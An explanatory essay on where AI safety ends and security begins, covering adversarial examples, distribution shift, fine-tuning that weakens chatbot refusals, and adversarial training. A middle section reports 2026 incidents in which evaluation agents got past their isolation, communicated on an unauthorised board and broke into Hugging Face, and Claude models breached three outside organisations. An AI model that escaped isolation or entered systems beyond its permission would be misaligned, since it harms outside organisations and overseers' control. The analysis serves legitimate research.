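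When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it emphasised national security and criminal misuse, as Zhao notes. This puts a criminal's use of a working chatbot under security, whereas Qi and colleagues think malicious use conflicts primarily with the objective of safety.

Putting one field inside the other ensures that no failure falls between them, but it still requires a test for which failures belong to the inner field. Blokland and Reniers use intent as the test, then suggest an alternative based on conflicting objectives.

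Blokland and Reniers picture each party's objectives as an arrow and look at the angle between two parties' arrows. At 0° the parties want exactly the same thing. Beyond 90° one party's progress sets the other back, and Blokland and Reniers argue that security issues are situations of this kind. The idea has some appeal for AI because it focuses on what the parties are trying to achieve rather than on whether they are wicked. But nobody knows how to measure the angle, and parties can have opposing objectives without posing a security problem to each other, as two bakeries on the same street do.

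### Where the tests disagree

The table applies three of the tests to five disputed cases. It leaves out the approach that treats one field as part of the other, which would assign every case to the larger field.

| Case | Intent | What gets hurt | Kind of disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curious user provokes a chatbot into offensive remarks | Unclear: the user meant to provoke it, but perhaps meant no harm | Safety for the people it offends, security for the guardrail | Security, if the user crafted the input |
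| A criminal makes a plain request and a working model helps | Usually security | Safety | Does not apply |
| A thief copies a model | Security | Security | Does not apply |
| A classifier treats one group of people unfairly | Safety, unless somebody poisoned the data | Safety | Does not apply to ordinary inputs |
| An agent pursues a goal that nobody intended | Safety, if only human intent counts | Safety for the developer, security for anyone whose system it enters | Does not apply |

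A stolen model is the easiest case to classify as a security failure. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* treats the loss of information as having no direct safety element. But the security label fits only the theft itself. If the thief removes the guardrails and sells the model to a fraudster, people outside the system get hurt, and the owner can no longer do much about it.

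Malicious use of a working model is harder to assign. In the defence Qi and colleagues describe, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, which is safety work, and then protect that refusal from people who try to get round it, which is security work. A criminal's case may therefore move from safety to security partway through a conversation, when the model refuses a plain request and he starts looking for a trick.

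The word "misuse" makes this harder, because car engineers use it differently. Zhao explains that ISO 21448, a safety standard for driver assistance and automated driving, covers risks from foreseeable misuse when no part of the car has failed. One example would be a driver who trusts the system on a road it wasn't designed for but doesn't intend to hurt anyone. A carmaker and a police force could agree that safety teams should prevent "misuse" but have different people in mind.

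Whether the unfair classifier is a safety failure depends on the definition of safety. Lin and colleagues point out that a medical system can be secure against data breaches and still be unsafe because of bias, and the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* includes fairness in its definition of AI safety. Under ISO 25010, the answer is less certain, because a recruitment model that wrongly rejects qualified women doesn't obviously endanger life, health, property or the environment. If no attacker was involved and nobody altered any data, it may count as neither a safety failure nor a security failure.

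Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, and Qi and colleagues do the same with AI that escapes human control. This is reasonable when an agent just does its task badly, like the cleaning robot that covers its own cameras. It is harder to justify when the agent plans, works around barriers and enters other people's systems, as security teams expect an attacker to do.

### The agent break-ins of 2026

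From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

The agents were taking part in an evaluation of their cyber abilities. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

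On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a separate set of break-ins. Three of its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

For Hugging Face, the July attack was a security breach. Something had entered its systems without permission, and the company had to stop it whether it came from a criminal gang or a test gone wrong. OpenAI had a safety failure, because its agents had harmed an outside organisation and the company hadn't meant them to. The two descriptions are compatible because each company draws the boundary around its own system. The same applies to Anthropic and the three organisations its models entered.

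There was also a failure inside OpenAI, where agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. Isolation is an ordinary security measure, but engineers usually think of it as protection against outsiders, and here the system got past a restriction set by its own developer. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet's additional category, in which a system harms itself, fits this failure better than either of the usual directions.

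Intent is much harder to apply. Lin and colleagues' examples of adversaries are all human: hackers, criminal organisations, state-backed actors and malicious insiders. If only human intent counts, the Hugging Face attack was an accident, which is a strange way to describe something that about 700 agents joined. If the agents' own aims count, they resemble the curious chatbot user, because by METR's account they acted deliberately but apparently not in order to harm Hugging Face. That is an inference about motive, and METR worded it cautiously.

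Blokland and Reniers were writing about the opposing objectives of people and organisations, but their idea fits this case fairly well. Hugging Face wanted to keep intruders out and the agents' plan required them to get in, so their objectives conflicted whether or not the agents had anything that could be called malice.

Lin and colleagues' example also suggests that malice matters less than it seems. If Alice had hired Eve to test the system, Eve would defeat the checksum in the same way as a hostile Eve would. The secret key is necessary because somebody on the line can study the protection and respond to it. An AI agent may be able to do that without wishing anyone harm. Its developer therefore needs security tools, such as strict access controls and monitoring that the agent can't switch off, to deal with a failure that would count as a safety failure under the intent test.

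The Anthropic cases differ in that somebody made a mistake in setting up the evaluations. Under the French classification, a misconfiguration is a human fault without intent to harm, but that may not be the whole explanation. If a model was carrying out its task against the wrong target, the remedy is mainly to set up the tests properly. If it had good evidence that the target was real and carried on regardless, its training needs attention too. Either way, the three organisations had suffered a breach, and would have needed to close it before they could find out which explanation was right.

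The kind-of-disturbance test helps very little here because it deals with altered inputs, while these cases depended on what the agents were trying to do and how people had set up and confined the evaluations.

### Which tests work before anyone knows the cause?

The dates of the Hugging Face attack roughly show when each kind of information becomes available. Hugging Face could report a breach within three days of the attack's end. OpenAI took another four days to connect the attack to its own agents, and METR's assessment of the agents' motive appeared about six weeks after the attack ended. A responder who needed to know the motive before choosing between a safety team and a security team would have waited until late August.

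The harm is usually the first thing people can establish. Hugging Face knew that an intruder had been in its systems, and a guard who finds an unreported truck inside the gate knows that the base was exposed. ISO 25010's definitions of safety and integrity are useful at this stage because they don't depend on the cause. An engineer can say that the gate log was changed without permission before finding out whether a hacker or a bug changed it. Blokland and Reniers' broad definition of safety can be applied just as early, but their narrower category of security can't be applied until there is evidence of intent.

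Identifying the kind of disturbance takes a little longer, because somebody has to recover and examine the input. The base's engineers could replay the camera's pictures the same afternoon and see whether fog or a strange pattern had caused the failure. If they found smoke, mud or a crooked bracket, they would still not know whether a person was to blame.

Investigators normally establish intent last, as in the FBI's long inquiry into TWA Flight 800, and sometimes nobody can establish it. With a chatbot, the only evidence of a user's purpose may be a few lines of text that either a bored teenager or a determined criminal could have written. With an AI agent, investigators also have to decide whether "intent" is the right word for what made it act.

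Establishing intent is still useful. The base needs to know it to decide whether to call the police, and it may affect who has to report the incident and who pays for the damage. It also helps the guards guess what will happen next, since a painter who failed on Monday may come back on Tuesday with a better pattern. To make that guess, though, they mainly need to know whether the cause of the failure can learn from it and try again. Fog can't do this, but a painter can, and so can some AI agents. The people responsible for such an agent may have to switch it off before they know why it acted as it did.

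## Why can an attack and an ordinary change of conditions cause the same failure?

The fog and the paint can both leave the log blank because the camera's model relies on patterns that separated vehicles from background in its training photographs, without a general concept of a truck. The model can fail when one of those patterns stops holding, whether weather breaks it by chance or an attacker breaks it on purpose.

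Suppose nearly every vehicle in the photographs had a sharp dark edge where its side met the pale road behind it. The failure could then happen as follows:

1. Engineers adjust the model to reduce its errors on the photographs. The edge helps, so the model comes to depend on it.
2. The engineers test the model on more photographs from the same collection. These have the edge too, so the model scores well and nobody notices the dependence.
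3. At the gate, something removes the edge. Fog blurs it, or the painter breaks it up with pale patches the colour of the road.
4. The model detects no vehicle, and the guardroom gets no report.

Only the third step depends on intent. A model that recognised vehicles by a more reliable pattern might still work despite the fog or the paint, although experiments on whether one defence protects against both have given mixed results.

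### Patterns that happen to go with the right answer

A spurious feature is a property that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with why the answer is right. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023), a philosophy paper on when people should trust a model, gives the example of a hospital that trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The positive images come from one public collection and the negative images from another. The collections also differ in how much empty space is above the patients' shoulders, and the model uses that difference. It does very well in tests because the test images come from the same two collections.

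The example is based on a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, who combined healthy lungs with the backgrounds of Covid patients' images and found that the model did worse. A new hospital could cause similar errors by positioning its patients differently. A patient who knew about the flaw and wanted a particular result might get it by standing a little higher or lower.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a standard test case called Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. If the background matches the bird in 95% of the training photographs, a model that classifies by background alone will be right 95% of the time. On a balanced set, where the background matches only half the time, the same model will be right 50% of the time, no better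 than chance. Mismatched birds are too rare in training to affect the average accuracy much, so engineers who check only the average may not foresee the problem.

### Patterns that people cannot see

People can see some of the patterns that models use, such as water behind a bird. Models may also use patterns too faint for people to notice, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many adversarial examples work by changing these faint patterns.

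Ilyas and colleagues define two kinds of useful feature for a model that chooses between two answers. Let y be +1 if a picture x shows a vehicle and −1 if it shows only background. A feature is any function f that turns the picture into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means f(x) tends to have the same sign as y. Let an attacker add a change δ to each picture, chosen from a permitted set Δ(x) to make y·f(x + δ) as low as possible. If the average of y·f(x + δ) is still above zero, the feature is robustly useful. If it falls below zero, the feature is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training uses both kinds, because both reduce the model's errors.

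To test whether non-robust features help a model, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph just enough to make an ordinary model put it in another class chosen at random, while leaving it looking almost unchanged. They then labelled the photograph with that class, so a picture of a horse might be labelled "dog". To a person, most of the resulting collection looked mislabelled.

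A new model trained on these pictures still classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a model trained on the original collection and about 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all pictures of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A model trained on those pictures still scored 43.7%. The faint alterations must therefore have carried a good deal of real information about horses and dogs.

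In roughly the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the photographs to keep mainly the features that an attack-resistant model used, then trained a new model on them in the ordinary way. The new model was much more resistant to attack than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from the data, not only from the training method.

This account may also explain why an attack designed for one model often works on another. If two suppliers train separate models on similar photographs, both models are likely to use some of the same faint patterns. The painter might therefore find a design that fools his own model and discover that it also fools the base's camera.

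There are some doubts about the account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, citing Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that don't exploit non-robust features. They also cite Gabriel Goh's finding that a model could get a small part of its accuracy in the random-label experiment from visible features that had leaked through. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the claim that non-robust features are generally useful. The features in these experiments came from models trained on labelled examples, and they might be of little use to a model trained in another way.

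Non-robust features also differ from spurious ones in when they fail. A water background stops being a good clue when the photographer moves inland. The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied still worked on new photographs from the same source, but became misleading when somebody altered them. A camera that relied on such patterns might perform well in every kind of weather and still miss the painted truck. Attacks and changes of conditions therefore don't always expose the same weakness, though they can.

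### Three ways to add up the losses

Researchers distinguish ordinary use, changed conditions and attack by what they average a model's loss over and where they take the worst case. Let ℓ(θ; x, y) be the loss, or penalty, when a model with settings θ sees picture x and the right answer is y. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. E_P means the average over pictures drawn from a distribution P.

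- **Average risk:** E_P[ℓ(θ; x, y)]. This is the average loss over one distribution.
- **Shift risk:** the maximum, over every distribution Q in a set 𝒬, of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]. This is the worst average loss over a set of distributions.
- **Attack risk:** E_P[maximum over δ in Δ(x) of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)]. Here the worst permitted change is made to each picture separately, and the average comes afterwards.

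Invented figures for the gate show how much the three risks can differ. Suppose trucks arrive in clear weather 90% of the time and in fog 10% of the time, and the camera misses 1% of them in clear weather and 40% in fog. The average risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.049, so the camera misses about one truck in twenty. If the set 𝒬 includes a week of unbroken fog, the shift risk is at least 0.40. Suppose also that for 70% of arriving trucks, the camera either misses the truck anyway or would miss it if it were painted in some permitted pattern. Then the attack risk is 0.70.

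Average risk describes the future well only if tomorrow's pictures come from the same source as today's, in the same proportions. Shift risk allows conditions to change, but only to distributions that someone included in the set, so it doesn't cover snow if nobody thought of it. Within each distribution, pictures still arrive by chance, and fog doesn't occur selectively around the trucks that would be easiest to hide.

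Attack risk allows the change to depend on the picture and the model, as if somebody had studied both, but the change must belong to the permitted set Δ(x). If engineers include only tiny changes to the brightness of each pixel, they can't infer from a low attack risk how the model will handle a boldly painted truck.

None of the formulas include motive. Attack risk can be written as a shift risk if 𝒬 contains every distribution that permitted changes to each picture could produce. A mathematician can therefore treat an attack as an extreme kind of distribution shift. For an engineer, the practical question is how precisely the change can be targeted.

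Vandenburgh argues that a trustworthy model doesn't have to withstand every conceivable attack, since human judgement doesn't either. Someone could fool a zoo visitor by painting a mule to look like a zebra, but hardly anyone does this, so visitors can normally trust what they see. In his view, the need for protection depends on whether attacks are likely where the model is used, and an organisation can sometimes deal with them by controlling who has access to the inputs. A hospital, for example, can restrict who adds X-rays to its records. He makes an exception for places where nobody can secure the inputs and skilled adversaries are likely. The gate camera is probably one of these exceptions, because it has to film whatever drives up.

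### A fault that appears once in a million uses

The difference between triggering a fault deliberately and encountering it by chance is largest when the fault is rare. Qi and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on safety and security that an attacker who controls the conditions that lead to a failure may trigger it every time, even if it would happen by chance only once in a million times.

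Suppose an AI service handles ten million uses a day, and it fails whenever it meets a certain odd combination of words, which appears once in a million uses. The expected number of accidents is 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10 a day. If the failures are independent, the number will vary from day to day, but a day with none will occur only about once in 22,000 days. The company can plan for a fault like this by estimating how much each accident costs, employing enough people to handle complaints, and deciding whether a repair is worth the money.

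Now suppose an attacker learns the combination of words and can enter it whenever he likes. A thousand ordinary uses would produce 0.001 failures on average, while a thousand of his attempts may produce a thousand. The one-in-a-million rate was based on how often ordinary users happened to type those words, so it does not apply when someone types them deliberately.

To exploit a failure, the attacker must be able to reproduce its cause. If a random electrical glitch in the company's computers caused the failure, knowing about it would help him little. In an intermediate case, his input might work only once in a hundred attempts. A thousand attempts would then cause about ten failures, as many as the whole public causes by accident in a day.

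The attacker also has to find the fault, and the accidents may help him. If he tried ordinary inputs at random, he would need a million attempts on average. But ten users a day already come across the fault, and one of them might post a picture of the strange result online, which could show him how to trigger it. Repairing the fault would prevent both the accidents and the attacks, so the safety and security teams would need the same repair even if they disagreed completely about how urgent it was.

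Qi and colleagues give this as a reason for security specialists to plan for the worst case instead of relying on probabilities, much as nuclear plant operators do with a design basis threat.

### Random noise and the nearest error

The connection between accidental and deliberate errors can be stated more precisely when the accident is random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that it shouldn't surprise anyone that tiny deliberate changes can fool an image model, given how often the same model fails on noisy pictures.

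A computer stores a colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high as a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so mathematicians can treat the picture as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Noise adds a small random amount to every number. In Ford and colleagues' analysis, each amount follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the noise level.

Somewhere in this space is a boundary, with correct answers on one side and errors on the other. Suppose the boundary is flat and the clean picture lies on the correct side at a distance d. Noise causes an error only if it pushes the picture more than d in the one direction that leads straight to the boundary. The push in that direction is itself a random amount with standard deviation σ. The error rate is therefore

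μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so d is about 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. An attacker who knows the right direction needs a change of length 0.23.

The noise has a typical length of σ√n, where n is the number of values in the picture. Here that is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. If 1% of random changes of this length cause an error, there must also be an error only 0.23 away from the original picture, about 167 times closer. The attacker's change can be this much smaller because all of it goes in the one direction that matters, while nearly all the noise goes in directions that don't. Spread evenly over the picture, the attacker's change would move each value by about 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a guard would not see.

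Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the flat-boundary formula fits several image models. For each test picture, they measured the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies caused errors, and used the formula to predict the distance to the nearest error. They then compared this prediction with the nearest error that an attack program could find. For most pictures, the two distances were close. For one photograph of a panda, the predicted distance was 0.246. One attack found an error at 0.189, and another found a different one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

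The paper also gives a bound that holds for a boundary of any shape, but it applies to typical noisy pictures, not to the clean original. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With the same figures, that distance is 0.23. The clean original could be much further from an error. For example, a model could be right about every picture within roughly 39 of the original and wrong about everything beyond. A noisy copy would usually lie close to the edge of that region, but the original would be at its centre, 39 from the nearest error. The measurements suggest that real models aren't much like this, but the bound alone doesn't prove that every clean photograph has an adversarial example close by.

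Ford and colleagues also found a failure that involved no attacker. One of their models was 57% accurate on pictures with strong noise when they added the noise in the computer's memory, but only 10% accurate on the published version of the same test. The published pictures were compressed files, and the compression had introduced slight flaws that a person could hardly see. The model labelled one picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" afterwards. Anyone shown only those two pictures might well have suspected an adversarial attack.

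Some researchers have concluded that people who study attacks and people who study damaged pictures seem to be working on essentially the same problem. This is well supported for random noise, where geometry connects the two kinds of failure. It is less certain for fog, which changes a picture systematically, and for large painted patterns, which don't have to stay close to the original picture.

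### Safeguards that weaken without an attack

Chatbots can lose their safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning. Companies often fine-tune a language model, training it further on their own examples, to make it better at a particular job. Researchers in this field mostly use "safety" broadly, to mean that the model refuses harmful requests, including those from people who intend harm.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models on widely used collections of harmless instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 rate the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% after training on another. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%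 and from 0.6% to 12.1%. The safeguards weakened even though nobody had tried to remove them. Deliberately training GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful examples did much more damage, raising the share to 91.8%.

They describe how this could affect a company that builds a chatbot for high school students. The company starts with a model that refuses harmful requests, trains it to explain schoolwork, and assumes it still refuses them. They also warn that an attacker might look for harmless-looking data that does unusual damage. If he found some, a reviewer who read every example might be unable to tell it from the company's training data.

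Both models are now long out of date, but the problem has persisted in newer experiments. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that as few as 100 harmless examples could raise the share of harmful requests that succeeded from almost zero to as much as 85.7%. General ability fell far less, by about 10% on a test of science questions, so a company that checked only whether its model still did the job might miss the damage. Randomly selected examples did about as much harm as examples chosen because they seemed likely to conflict with the safeguards.

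Guo and colleagues restored the refusals with a few safety examples. They take this as a sign that the model can still recognise a harmful request after fine-tuning, but that recognising it no longer leads the model to refuse. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a milder effect in two fairly small models. Training them on school mathematics problems weakened their refusals substantially, though less than training on harmful material did. A training method designed to protect the refusals preserved them much better.

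Further training doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. Medical training made three families of models less safe, but the UltraMedical family was consistently safer than its original. In another family, the effect depended on model size.

Researchers still disagree about why further training weakens a model's safeguards. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), some think that the original safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, while others emphasise how closely the new data resembles the old safety data. Others describe a "safe basin", a region of settings within which the model keeps its safeguards and from which further training can push it. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware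 Probing* (2025) suggests that the changes that make a model more useful overlap with those that make it less safe, so the damage is partly a side effect of the improvement the company wanted. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) offers a theory of this trade-off, in which the damage depends on how similar the sets of data are and how sensitive the original model is to small changes in its settings.

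Fine-tuning changes the model, whereas fog and paint change the input. In the formulas above, θ changes while the harmful request x may stay the same. But as with fog and paint, an ordinary change and an attack can expose the same weakness. The model's refusals depend on something fragile, which either a careless customer or a hostile one can disturb.

### What an attacker does that the weather cannot

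An attacker differs from bad weather even when both cause failures through the same weakness, because an attacker can choose when to act. In the invented figures for the gate, the camera misses 4.9% of trucks overall but 40% in fog. An honest driver arrives when the delivery is due, usually in clear weather, but a hostile one can read the forecast and wait for fog. Waiting raises his chance of getting past the camera from about one in twenty to two in five, without any paint or other change to the truck or camera.

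He can also try more than once. If each attempt in fog has an independent 40% chance of success, and he can turn round and leave whenever the guards come out, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The guards can greatly reduce this chance by stopping him after the first attempt, but that would not reduce the number of trucks that fog hides by accident.

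Most importantly, an adaptive adversary searches for failures. Ford and colleagues' attack program found a small change that caused an error because it used information about the model to choose the direction of the change. Random noise rarely points in that direction. The painter can search too, and engineers who measure how often the camera fails in a year of ordinary weather will learn very little about how long he would need to find a failure.

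Some security problems have no counterpart in distribution shift. If a thief copies the model's files, the original camera still gives the same answer to every picture. Its average risk, shift risk and attack risk stay the same because they measure only the camera's mistakes, which the theft doesn't change. A leak doesn't always involve an attacker, since an employee could publish the files by accident, but changes in weather or traffic don't cause leaks.

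The theft can still make a later attack easier, because the painter could test patterns on the copy at home without sending any reports to the guardroom. Better training photographs wouldn't have prevented the theft. The base would have needed to control who could access the files and to notice when someone copied them.

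## Does protection against accidents also protect against attacks?

Protection against accidents sometimes protects against attacks too, but not reliably. Safeguards that reduce harm among a chatbot's ordinary users have failed against people who set out to defeat them. Conversely, training an image model to resist attacks has made it better at reading noisy images but worse at reading foggy ones. If one team at the base makes the gate camera resistant to paint, someone still has to check how well it works in fog.

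Most of the image experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used older models, so their exact figures are out of date. They are still worth reading because the researchers studied attacks and ordinary changes together, and in several cases worked out why the results differed.

### How adversarial training works

In adversarial training, engineers attack their own model while it is learning:

1. They take a training photograph with a known right answer, such as a truck.
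2. They use the model's current settings to search for a change, within a fixed limit, that raises the model's loss as much as possible.
3. They adjust the model so that it gives the right answer on the altered photograph.
4. They move on to other photographs and search again each time, because the adjusted model has different weaknesses.

In terms of the earlier formulas, ordinary training lowers the average risk and adversarial training lowers the attack risk.

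The type of limit on the change greatly affects what an attacker can do. An ℓ₂ limit restricts the length of the whole change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), so an attacker who alters more of the picture has to alter each part less. An ℓ∞ limit restricts only the largest change to any one value, so the attacker can alter every pixel by the full amount. The painter at the gate isn't bound by either limit.

### A defeated defence that still made a model steadier

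*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduces two tests that involve no attacker. Both use photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C contains photographs with 15 kinds of damage, including fog, snow, blur and noise, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet-P contains short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, such as by tilting or brightening, and testers count how often the model's answer changes.

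Hendrycks and Dietterich included a model trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already defeated. The model was a ResNet-50, a widely used design. On a smaller version of ImageNet-P, its answer flipped 41% less often with the defence, and it improved across noise, blur, weather and digital distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that a successful attack on a defence is not a decisive reason to discard it.

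However, the result concerns consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. A camera that labelled every frame "background" would be perfectly consistent but would miss every truck. The result also comes from only one model. Still, a security team that dropped the defence because attackers had beaten it might unknowingly make the model less consistent in ordinary use.

### Better in noise, worse in fog

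Adversarial training makes some conditions harder for a model, including fog. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of training a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested each model on damaged versions of the pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each model classified correctly, averaged over five levels of severity for the damaged ones.

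| Pictures | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise (grain from the way light arrives) | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Blur like that of frosted glass | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Changed contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |

Adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy by 9 percentage points on undamaged pictures and by 17 on foggy ones, so a general loss of accuracy explains only part of the drop on foggy pictures.

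Yin and colleagues explain these results by frequency. A picture is a sum of patterns, from broad, gradual changes in light (low frequencies) to fine texture and sharp edges (high frequencies). Noise and small attacks on an ordinary model both contain relatively more fine detail than natural pictures do, while fog and changes in contrast mostly affect the broad patterns. A model that trains on such attacks learns to rely less on fine detail and more on the broad patterns. This helps against noise but not in fog, which changes the broad patterns the model relies on.

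To test this, the researchers added noise of a fixed total size and varied only its frequency. When the noise was in the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary model made less than half as many errors as the models trained on attacks or random noise. With high-frequency noise, those two models did far better than the ordinary one. Filtering out fine detail before the picture reached the model also improved accuracy on noisy and blurred pictures but reduced it on foggy ones.

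Frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise with the same frequency statistics as fog, thinking this might prepare it for fog. Instead, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suspect that natural pictures have so much information in the low frequencies that a model can't easily learn to ignore disturbances there. For the base, this means that training data that statistically resembles fog may not be a substitute for photographs taken in fog.

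Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on how you average the results. Average accuracy across all kinds of damage rose from 77% to 81%. But a standard score for this test divides each error rate by the ordinary model's and averages the ratios, and adversarial training was 8% worse on that score. Errors on brightened pictures rose from 5% to 13%, about two and a half times as many, which outweighed the near halving of errors on shot noise. Both averages are poor guides for a gate where noise is rare and fog is common.

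AutoAugment, in the last column, trains a model on an automatically chosen mixture of image transformations. Its designers tuned it for accuracy on ordinary pictures, but it also improved the results for all but one kind of damage. Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from the mixture so that the model wouldn't be trained on the same kinds of damage used in the test. The results are good evidence that AutoAugment helps against accidents, but they don't establish that it stops attackers. The model also still did worse than the ordinary one at some frequencies.

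It is risky to assume that a filter that works against accidental noise will also stop attackers, because an attacker can change the attack in response to the filter, while camera noise stays the same. Some researchers had proposed compressing pictures as a defence, on the theory that compression removes the fine detail containing the adversarial changes. Yin and colleagues argue that this shouldn't work, because the ordinary model is vulnerable at nearly every frequency and an attacker can search for errors in the broad, low-frequency patterns instead. When they attacked the adversarially trained model, the successful changes were indeed concentrated more in the low frequencies.

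### Artificial damage and real conditions

A computer program generated the fog in these tests. Researchers use artificial damage because they can apply it to thousands of labelled pictures and control its severity, but a model's score may be a poor guide to how it handles real fog. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) found that robustness to artificial changes often behaves differently from robustness to natural ones. Training on more data was the main method that improved robustness across natural changes.

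They also argue for taking a model's ordinary accuracy into account before crediting a special measure with making it robust, because a more accurate model usually does better on damaged pictures too. Hendrycks and Dietterich had noticed this when they compared several years of image models. The newer models made fewer errors on damaged pictures, mostly because they made fewer errors on everything.

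Artificial tests have some value. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some sets of artificial damage predict robustness to natural changes much better than others. The base could ask its supplier which kinds of damage it tested and whether anyone has checked the results against photographs from a real gate.

Protection against one kind of accident may not protect against even another kind of accident. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a model for other types. It would therefore be optimistic to expect such training to protect against an attacker who is looking for whatever the engineers left out.

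### Why resisting attacks can mean relying on the background

Adversarial training can also make a model depend more on a picture's background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, distinguish core features, which determine the right answer, from spurious ones, such as the background. They first analyse a simple model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features.

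Suppose the truck's shape is the core feature, the pale road behind it is the spurious one, and the two carry almost the same signal in training. The model could give the shape a weight of 1 and the road 0, or give each ½. The two versions produce nearly the same answers on undisturbed pictures. An ℓ₂ attack of size ε can move the first version's answer by ε, but the second's by only ε × √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71ε, because the attacker has to divide the change between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the version that uses the road.

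An ℓ∞ attacker can change each feature by up to ε, however much it changes the other. If the model gives the shape and the road a weight of ½ each, the attacker can move the answer by ε × (½ + ½) = ε. That is as far as it could when the model used only the shape, so adding the road gives no extra protection against this attacker. But if the road's signal is twice as large as the shape's, the model can use the road alone with a weight of ½, and the attacker can move the answer by only ε/2.

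Moayeri and colleagues prove a general version for this kind of model when its features and errors follow bell curves. The loss under attack is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²,

where σ² is the model's ordinary mean squared error, c₁ = √(2/π), c₂ = 1 − c₁², and ‖θ‖ is the size of the weights. An ℓ₂ attack calls for the ordinary length of the list of weights, and an ℓ∞ attack for the sum of their absolute values. If ε is zero, the formula reduces to σ², and the best model uses only core features. As ε grows, large weights become expensive, and a model may accept a slightly higher ordinary error in return for weights that give the attacker less to work with.

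To see whether real image models behave this way, they tested 20 adversarially trained ones. They used two sizes of ResNet, both kinds of limit and five attack sizes, and compared the results with ordinary models:

- **ObjectNet:** People photographed household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, angles and rotations. The adversarially trained models lost more accuracy here than their lower accuracy on ordinary pictures would predict.
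- **ImageNet-9:** The testers pasted objects onto new backgrounds, either from the same class of picture or from a random one. Random backgrounds caused a bigger drop for nine of the ten ℓ₂ models than for ordinary ones, and for five of the ten ℓ∞ models. Accuracy fell by 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for one trained against ℓ₂ attacks.
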